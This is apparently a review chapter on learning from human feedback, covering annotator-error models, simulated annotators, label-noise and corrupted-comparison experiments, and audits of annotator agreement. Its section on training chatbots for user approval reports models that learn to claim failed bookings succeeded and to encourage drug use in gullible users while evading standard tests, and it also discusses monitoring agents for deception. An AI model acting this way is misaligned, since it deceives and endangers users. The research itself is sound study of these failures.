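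Lang and Forré (2025) argue in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that writing down annotators' beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic. They instead describe beliefs in terms of broader features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. If annotators approve because they think the hand is holding the ball, the learner should attribute their approval to holding the ball, not to what the hand actually did.

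To recover the value of each feature, the learner needs cases in which annotators' beliefs about the features differ. If annotators consider an answer accurate whenever they consider it complete, their ratings reveal only the combined value of accuracy and completeness. An answer that seems accurate but incomplete would help to separate the two. The developer doesn't need to know the annotators' exact features, as long as the assumed model can represent every goal and pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

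Li and colleagues object that methods with hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to open-ended tasks. In their method, a monitor model reads the full record of an agent's actions and reports any deception. A verifier then checks the report and penalises the agent if the report is correct. With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent does best by being honest. An imperfect verifier can also work if, among other conditions, its average error on every possible report stays below half the reward for a correct report. A single kind of deception that the verifier consistently misses could break this guarantee. In role-playing tests with small language models, the method mitigated deception 26% better than the strongest alternative.

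### Telling preferences from mistakes

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes. Suppose a chess player loses most of their games. They may want to win but play badly, or they may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine which explanation is right. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the planner $p$ is everything that turns it into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

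Any reward function can explain any policy, because some planner would turn the one into the other. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do. The Boltzmann formula is a simple illustration. It depends only on the product $\beta r$, and

$$\beta r=(-\beta)(-r).$$

Someone who tends to choose what they like behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who tends to choose what they dislike. Researchers rule out the second explanation by assuming, rather than observing, that $\beta$ is positive.

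Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. Once the chess player's moves are known, three very simple explanations fit them all. The player may have no preferences and just happen to make these moves, may want to make exactly these moves, or may want to avoid them and fail every time. The sensible explanation, that the player wants to win but overlooks certain threats, needs extra detail about which threats and when. Reversing both its planner and its reward gives another explanation that is about equally simple. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language for measuring simplicity, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is supported only by an informal argument.

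People's beliefs add to the ambiguity. Someone who carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may just expect rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if researchers assume the wrong beliefs, their model can fit behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong rewards. But it also cites a result that some predictions about how people would act in new circumstances are the same for every explanation that fits their behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines which actions by an AI agent remain possible when an observer can't determine the agent's model of the world.

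A wrong model can quickly produce great confidence. Suppose the person in the rug example presses the off switch ten times because the robot's motor is noisy. The robot treats every press as independent evidence about the rug, so each one multiplies the odds that they mind it by 3.3. After ten presses, the odds are about 140,000 to 1.

Training a policy on an incorrect reward can then amplify the error, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows for rewards that are partly real and partly spurious. For example, suppose 90% of people find reply A acceptable and 50% find reply B acceptable, while a reward model gives half its weight to acceptability and half to a confident tone that only B has. A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.75. If the base model writes each reply half the time, training with a weak penalty for drifting from that model ($\lambda=0.1$ in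 the paper's formula) raises B's share to 95% and lowers average acceptability from 70% to 52%.

### Richer models, more kinds of input and lasting uncertainty

One response is to model people's mistakes more accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the richer models it reviews assume a person's way of acting stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. For example, someone new to a city may try a different café every day without liking variety. Such models can correct known errors, but they still need assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so they must already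 share some such assumptions.

Combining several kinds of input can help because their errors differ. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the different responses, so that demonstrations, corrections and comparisons all update the same belief. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most useful at first, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. In the rug example, the robot could ask the person to compare a path across the rug with one around it. Motor noise would be the same on both paths, so it shouldn't affect the answer. But multiplying probabilities, like majority vote, doesn't correct a false belief that affects every response. Asking the chess player what they want helps only if the robot assumes the answer is sincere.

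In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that machines should start out unsure of people's preferences and keep learning about them from behaviour while in use. He concedes that uncertainty makes no difference once the machine can get no more evidence, because it can then act on the average of the possible goals, as the robot in the paperclip game does on its only turn. A policy that trains against a fixed reward model is in a similar position until the developer collects new feedback.

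The robot also has to be uncertain about its model of the person. Suppose the robot in the rug example had assigned a 1% chance to the person pressing the switch every time for some unrelated reason. After ten presses, the odds that the person minds the rug would be about 29 to 1 instead of 140,000 to 1, so the robot might still have a reason to ask. This helps only if the true explanation is one the designer included, or if it falls within a broad enough category in the model.

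## Simulations with artificial annotators

A researcher who replaces the annotator with a program can train the same system many times while varying only one kind of error. Real people usually make several kinds of error at once.

### Annotators with a single flaw

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated annotators for testing robot learning. The tasks were to make a two-legged and a four-legged body walk, and to make a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into a hole. Each task has a formula for the true reward, which the learner can't see. The annotator compares two short clips of the learner's behaviour. An ideal annotator always picks the clip with the higher total reward, and the others each have one flaw:

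- The **mistaken** annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The **noisy** annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls.
- The **short-sighted** annotator gives each moment 90% of the weight of the next one. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.
- The **skipping** annotator doesn't answer if both clips are poor.
- The **tie-calling** annotator declares a tie if the two totals are close.

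The two learning methods in the study worked fairly well with annotators who skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the mistaken and noisy ones. A common remedy for wrong labels, training the reward model to be 95% rather than 100% sure of each one, barely helped. On the four-legged task, the annotators who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the ideal one, probably because the ideal annotator picks a winner even when two clips hardly differ, so the learner treats a trivial difference as a real preference.

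Researchers still use these artificial annotators, sometimes with changes that alter what an annotator's flaw means. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to give feedback on one clip at a time. Its annotators skip answers at random, whereas in the original a skipped answer means that both clips were poor.

### Flipping comparisons before training a language model

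Some of these flaws make little sense for text, since readers don't usually judge an answer by its last few words. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, designed a similar test for language models:

1. They trained a large model to score replies and treated its scores as the truth.
2. A smaller model wrote eight replies to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs.
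3. The scoring model picked the better reply in each pair, and the researchers made between 5% and 50% of these choices wrong.
4. The smaller model trained on the choices with DPO. Its win rate was the share of test prompts on which the scoring model preferred its new reply to one from before this training.

On both summarising and dialogue, the win rate fell faster as errors became more common. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point rise in errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat its earlier version at an error rate of 45%, but was worse than it at 50%.

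Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the steep fall. Flipping a share $\epsilon$ of labels at random shrinks any average tendency in the data by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$. To detect a weak tendency as reliably as before, the learner needs about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A dataset of fixed size can absorb the first few errors but not the last. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of roughly 20% to 40% in real preference data, so some datasets may be close to the steep part of the curve.

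Other experiments found smaller drops in performance. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's HH dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. On HH, the best of five alternative training objectives still won 82.1% with 40% of labels flipped. But HH contains human choices, so some labels may already have been wrong before any were flipped. If 30% were wrong, flipping 40% at random would raise the error rate to only 46%, because some flips would correct a mistake.

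Studies also define error rates differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports average scores on a standard benchmark for reward models trained with different shares of random labels. The score was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%; guessing would score 0.5. A random choice between two replies is right half the time, so 75% random labels means roughly 38% wrong labels. Measured by the share of wrong labels, scores again fall most steeply as errors approach 50%.

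The 50% limit applies to questions with two possible answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers training on problems with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. For some problems, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Beyond that, models differed sharply. A Qwen model tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics, while a Llama model deteriorated at 50%. Wrong answers to different problems may have little in common, so a model can sometimes learn the right method from a minority of correct answers.

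### Errors that follow a pattern

Gao and colleagues compared purely random flips, choices made by a Bradley–Terry-like formula, and choices based on scores with random noise added. They found that the type of error made no significant difference at a given error rate. In all three, however, annotators choose the better reply more often than not as long as the error rate is below 50%. If some feature of the replies, such as length, misleads annotators, the learner can pick up the same bias.

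*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the length of the replies. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model ranked correctly, so 50% is chance:

| Method and type of flip | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
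| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of labels by length damaged DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO, a variant meant to withstand wrong labels, fell below chance once 20% of labels were flipped by length. The DPO figures don't fall steadily, so small differences between them may mean little, but the gap between random and length-based flipping is large.

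One response to labelling errors is to model them along with the preferences. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this by estimating how likely each label is to be wrong, and its estimates closely matched the errors the researchers had introduced. Real errors may depend on features that such a method leaves out.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, a method that tries to find and remove wrong labels. Artificial annotators compared clips of simulated robots and erred on 10% to 40% of comparisons, for instance because two clips looked alike. In most settings, methods with no filter did better than RIME. A random error tends to conflict with the labels around it, but errors that share a cause are consistent with each other, so a filter may mistake them for real preferences. Some patterned errors are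 still easy to catch. On the two-legged walking task, RIME coped better with errors tied to the force of the robot's movements than with random ones.

Filtering pairs by how far apart the two replies score has a similar limit. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs with similar scores, which helped when errors were concentrated in close calls but not when they were purely random. A cut-off that removed more than half of the pairs still improved the result. But the researchers measured closeness with the same scoring model that determined which reply was better, which a developer wouldn't have.

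### Corrupted comparisons

Someone who wants to damage a model can submit false preferences. The experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) give a rough idea of how many corrupted comparisons it takes to change a reward model, although the paper didn't study attackers. Swapping labels at random halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies once 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, and 33% for a larger one.

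A smaller gap doesn't necessarily change which reply wins. If 90% of people prefer one reply, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.2. Swapping 16% of the labels lowers the apparent majority to 77% and the gap to 1.2, but the same reply still comes first. This helps explain why accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were wrong. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice. The small model did reverse its ranking of 11% of pairs, but retraining on identical data could have caused some of those reversals.

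Corrupting the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than corrupting the 30% with the largest, and left the reward models having learned almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that errors on close calls are no worse than random ones, probably because their annotators were close to guessing on such pairs, while Wu reversed every one of them, making the labels consistently wrong. An attacker is also unlikely to choose pairs at random, so the share of labels that must be swapped at random to do damage may overestimate the share an attacker would need.

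Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels swapped, the chosen replies scored no better than random ones under a reward model trained on the original labels. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so the choices would have appeared to be improving.

### Getting more from each question

Simulated annotators also make it cheap to compare ways of choosing questions. On B-Pref's four-legged task, asking about pairs for which the reward models' predictions were uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs. This was true even with the annotator that could call ties, although it called more of them among the uncertain pairs.

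Changing the form of the question can save even more. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, taught a classifier to tell positive words, such as "healthy", from negative ones, such as "scary". They compared three types of question: label one word, pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it, or rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. In each case, the learner chose the words that it expected to be most informative. These are the figures for reaching 75% accuracy, with the total time worked out from the other two columns:

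| Question | Number needed | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Having annotators pick from four words instead of labeling one cuts the number of questions by 64% but the time by only 47%. A label has two possible answers and gives at most one bit of information, while the selection question has eight and gives up to three, which fits the roughly threefold drop in questions. But each selection question takes about 50% longer because annotators have to read and compare four words.

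Ranking needs the fewest questions but takes slightly longer overall than selection. In timing tests, a selection question took about 4 seconds plus 0.63 seconds per word, while ranking took about 4.4 seconds per word. The best list size for selection was three words, since choosing from ten required fewer questions but took more time. For ranking, the calculated best size was ten words, the longest list considered. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone.

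Real people supplied only the timings, 83 for selection and 63 for ranking. The answers came from a program that drew on crowdsourced ratings of each word. Simulated annotators don't get tired or careless while ranking ten words, so the saving with real annotators could be smaller. The paper acknowledges that fatigue and the other words on the screen may affect people's answers, but its model ignores both effects.

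### Models trained to please simulated users

The simulated annotators discussed so far make mistakes that don't depend on the model's attempts to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that can win approval by exploiting a user's weaknesses. They took a Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Chatbots' pursuit of user approval became a practical concern in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

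In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

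These results partly follow from the set-up, since the researchers designed simulated users who reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback is unrepresentative and that one of their four settings is unrealistic. In a more informative test, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations were easy to exploit. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

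Good feedback from the majority didn't prevent this because the chatbot had background information about each user. It could learn to treat gullible users differently from everyone else, and the majority's ratings affected only how it treated everyone else. Paid annotators are usually harder to exploit individually, since the model has no information about them and can only learn tricks that work on average.

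The users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This cue was unusually clear, but the effect also appeared with other cues.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched those of the original model. Williams and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with real users because of the cost and ethical problems.

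### A simulated partner in Minecraft

Solving an assistance game requires a model of how the person behaves. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a partner build houses in Minecraft. The partner sees a plan of the house, but the assistant sees only the partner's actions and the blocks in place. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct action on a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

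A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the partner's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

The researchers compared eight simulated partners. Two were trained only to maximise reward, and they built much faster than people. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Others imitated recordings of five people, but small errors accumulated and the best finished only 9% in that time. The most realistic partners combined imitation with planning, and one finished 26%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising partners performed worst across the full set of partners. This is evidence against the common assumption that people are rational apart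 from some random noise.

With the partner the researchers chose, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the partner had to place or remove, from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy a human expert reduced it only to 241.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested both assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and participants weren't told which helper was which. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The two assistants therefore ranked in the same order as in the simulation, although the test was small and used a world of only about 1,100 blocks.

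### Errors that nobody programmed

Most of the studies of wrong labels have no such test with people. B-Pref and Gao and colleagues also introduce one flaw at a time, while a real annotator may be tired, short-sighted and biased towards long answers at once. Both teams note that researchers could combine flaws, but they would still have to know which flaws to include and how common each one is. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 4% in one public dataset of human preferences, 39% in another and 48% in a third.

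People may also judge something other than what the researcher measures. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human choices with the true reward formula on a task in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The choices contradicted the formula 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise and imitates it by flipping labels at random in a different task. But random guessing would produce about 50% contradictions, so 60% suggests that people were consistently responding to something else, perhaps how smooth the movement looked. B-Pref's simulated annotators all start from the same formula that later scores the robot, so they would reveal such a mismatch only if a researcher had anticipated it and programmed it in.

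## Audits of the data that people have supplied

A simulated annotator makes the errors that its designer chose. Researchers can find out what errors real annotators make by reviewing judgements that people have already given. They can compare different people's answers to the same question, or one person's answers on different occasions, and look at who the annotators were. Since ChatGPT appeared, they have also had to check whether a person produced the answers.

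### How often annotators agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an early RLHF project at OpenAI, reported that labellers comparing two summaries of a text agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Their agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a person's summary and a weaker model's. It rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion probably resolved much of the disagreement by bringing up things like overlooked mistakes, although some researchers may also have deferred to a colleague.

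OpenAI reported similar rates for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors who supplied the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The formula that converts 73% agreement into 84% accuracy assumes that errors are independent and that each comparison has a single right answer. Newer datasets give reasons to doubt that most comparisons have one.

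*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a lower rate, 63%, for Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's approach partly explains the lower rate. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company let its workers interpret the two terms "as they see fit" and didn't filter the workers by agreement. It hoped that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked set.

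The wording of the question also affects the agreement rate. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. An overall verdict requires each person to decide how much risk a useful answer is worth. Allowing ties also affects agreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of replies. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred a reply and the other called a tie.

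### Agreement after cleaning

Two newer public datasets have several judgements per item. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of replies. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair: two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators scored replies on five-point scales, with up to five people per reply.

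On such scales, exact agreement is a crude measure, because 3 against 4 counts as much as 0 against 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024) instead reports a weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}},$$

where $O_{ab}$ is the share of items that one annotator scores $a$ and another scores $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance. A gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

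For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 at first and 0.706 in the published data. Before publishing, the developers kept only the three most similar annotations for each reply and removed annotators whom they distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Such cleaning raises agreement even if it doesn't improve the labels. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three of them will match, so keeping the three most similar answers produces perfect agreement even though the answers contain no information. The effect also occurs on a five-point scale, but it is weaker.

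*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the discarded HelpSteer2 annotations and used each person's scores to determine which reply they preferred. Agreement on these preferences, measured by kappa, was 0.389, and for MultiPref it was 0.268. Agreement can be just as low on more abstract criteria. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers on the research platform Prolific judged how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. The average worker's agreement with the mean of the others was 0.320 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa.

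### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one reply and at least one significantly preferred the other.

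The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more likely causes to each:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
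| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. For example, two annotators may understand a question about Schrödinger's cat and still want explanations at different levels. But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and when three of them labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). Length is also an easy cause to assign, since most pairs of replies differ in length. An annotator who overlooked a mistake in the longer reply would look like someone who prefers long replies.

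*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may disagree about an ambiguous sentence but not about a clear one. The paper also separates random variation from systematic variation, meaning a pattern that a model could learn, such as one group regularly finding a phrase offensive. Systematic variation is different from systematic error that all annotators share, which produces no disagreement to audit.

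### Whether people agree with themselves

It's harder to explain why someone would contradict their own earlier answer than why people with different tastes would disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to pair similar prompts within each person's data, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

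By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median seems too high for a set in which only 20% of pairs were inconsistent. It probably comes from the larger set of about 44,000 pairs used in a robustness check, since 55% of those were inconsistent.

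These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and an annotator should give different scores to replies that differ in quality. PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is worse than the other. For these four, annotators scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 27% of cases. The researchers considered this the right response, but the headline rate includes these cases as inconsistencies.

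The threshold also makes a high rate likely. Fifteen points is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, and in a bell-shaped distribution 32% of shifts are larger than one standard deviation, whatever its size. The typical shift of 15 points is more informative than the rate.

The other three PluriHarms pairs make the same request in different words, so they provide a cleaner test. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for those two prompts were 15 points apart, so people may have seen a real difference between them. A difference in meaning is less likely to explain the gaps between scores for two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, where the averages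 were almost equal (48 and 49) but 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

### From no opinion to a real preference

To study the causes, Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange twice and the scores were 15 to 90 points apart. They sorted these by hand into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. There were 25 of these. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to questions about policy changed almost at random between interviews.
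- A **constructed preference** is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. There were 14. A chatbot declined to judge whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one annotator scored this at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from misreading the reply or misusing the scale. There were four. In one, the chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and the annotator scored this at 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.
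- A **genuine preference** reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled. The single example was a reply agreeing with a political opinion, which received scores of 63 and 85.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest handling each type differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the form or screen annotators where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

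The sorting relied heavily on what the exchange was about, because nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into the first group, since the researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But an annotator might give a greeting 50 one time because it is nothing special and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it. That annotator has an opinion but no clear scale for expressing it. The proportions also don't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole, because the sample excluded stable answers, which are the most likely to be genuine preferences.

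### Majority verdicts on harm

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. These results use a different measure of inconsistency from the 15-point threshold. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

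$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their scores, chosen at random}}.$$

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the other, less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

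To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine these two counts.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator is inconsistent. Suppose the self-harm theme contains a question about keeping a home safe and a request for methods. An annotator who scores them 10 and 90 has a high variance within the theme, while one who scores both at 90 because of the topic has none. If their scores vary equally overall, the more discerning annotator gets the higher ratio. This could also explain why people with low ratios gave higher harm scores. The evidence that annotators disagree systematically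 about harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the stricter ones are more reliable.

The annotators' age, politics, education and psychological traits barely predicted their ratios, so a developer couldn't use this information to screen people in advance. It is unclear how far the findings apply to comparisons, which are less sensitive to shifts in a person's standards. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one reply is clearly better.

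### Separating instability from real differences

Studies of annotator disagreement make different assumptions about what it means. Huang and colleagues, whose method gives reliable annotators more weight, assume a hidden true preference for each comparison, though they describe it as a statistical device. Zhang and colleagues treat most dissent as legitimate, as do Chua and colleagues in their study of Malaysian annotators. Repeating questions can help to determine which assumption is right.

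Suppose that annotator $i$ picks the first of two replies with probability $q_i$ each time they see the pair. Let $S$ be the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers, and $B$ the rate at which two different people agree. Then, averaging over pairs,

$$S-B=2\operatorname{Var}(q_i),$$

where the variance is taken across annotators. If everyone has the same $q_i$, people agree with themselves no more often than with each other, and all the disagreement is instability. If people always repeat their answers, all of it comes from stable differences. With $B=73\%$ and $S=90\%$, people contradict themselves 10% of the time, and the other 17 points of disagreement come from stable differences between them.

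The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers. If they do remember, they will look more stable than they are. Stable differences between annotators can also have causes other than values. One annotator may always favour the reply on the left, which a developer can detect by swapping the order. Another may take "helpful" to mean informative while a colleague takes it to mean comforting. Both will be consistent, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such cases.

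Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, although adding them is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the measured consistency of an annotator who is 80% consistent is typically off by about nine percentage points due to chance. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

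### Whose judgements the data contain

The groups who supply this data can be small. About 40 contractors produced the training labels for InstructGPT, and more than 96% of its data was in English. OpenAI tested how well the labellers' preferences generalised to other people by training reward models on data from four-fifths of them. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. The drop is small, but all the labellers came through the same suppliers, so the test is weak evidence about people outside that pool. Anthropic's early annotators were mostly white, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the company selected them for strong writing.

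Data cleaning can narrow the pool of annotators further. HelpSteer2 removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which removes careless people but could also remove those with minority views.

A 2024 survey of young Malaysians, cited by Chua and colleagues, shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Overall, 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Support for the privileges was 73% among Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Five annotators drawn at random from the Malay respondents would have a majority for the privileges 87% of the time, and five from East Malaysia would have a majority for equal treatment 76% of the time.

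The rule for combining answers can also change the result. In Chua and colleagues' data, three people accepted or rejected each of three replies to a prompt. A majority accepted the first reply on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. Choosing one winner per prompt instead gave the first reply 57 wins, the second 36 and the third 14. Some of the first reply's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, which are common with only three votes.

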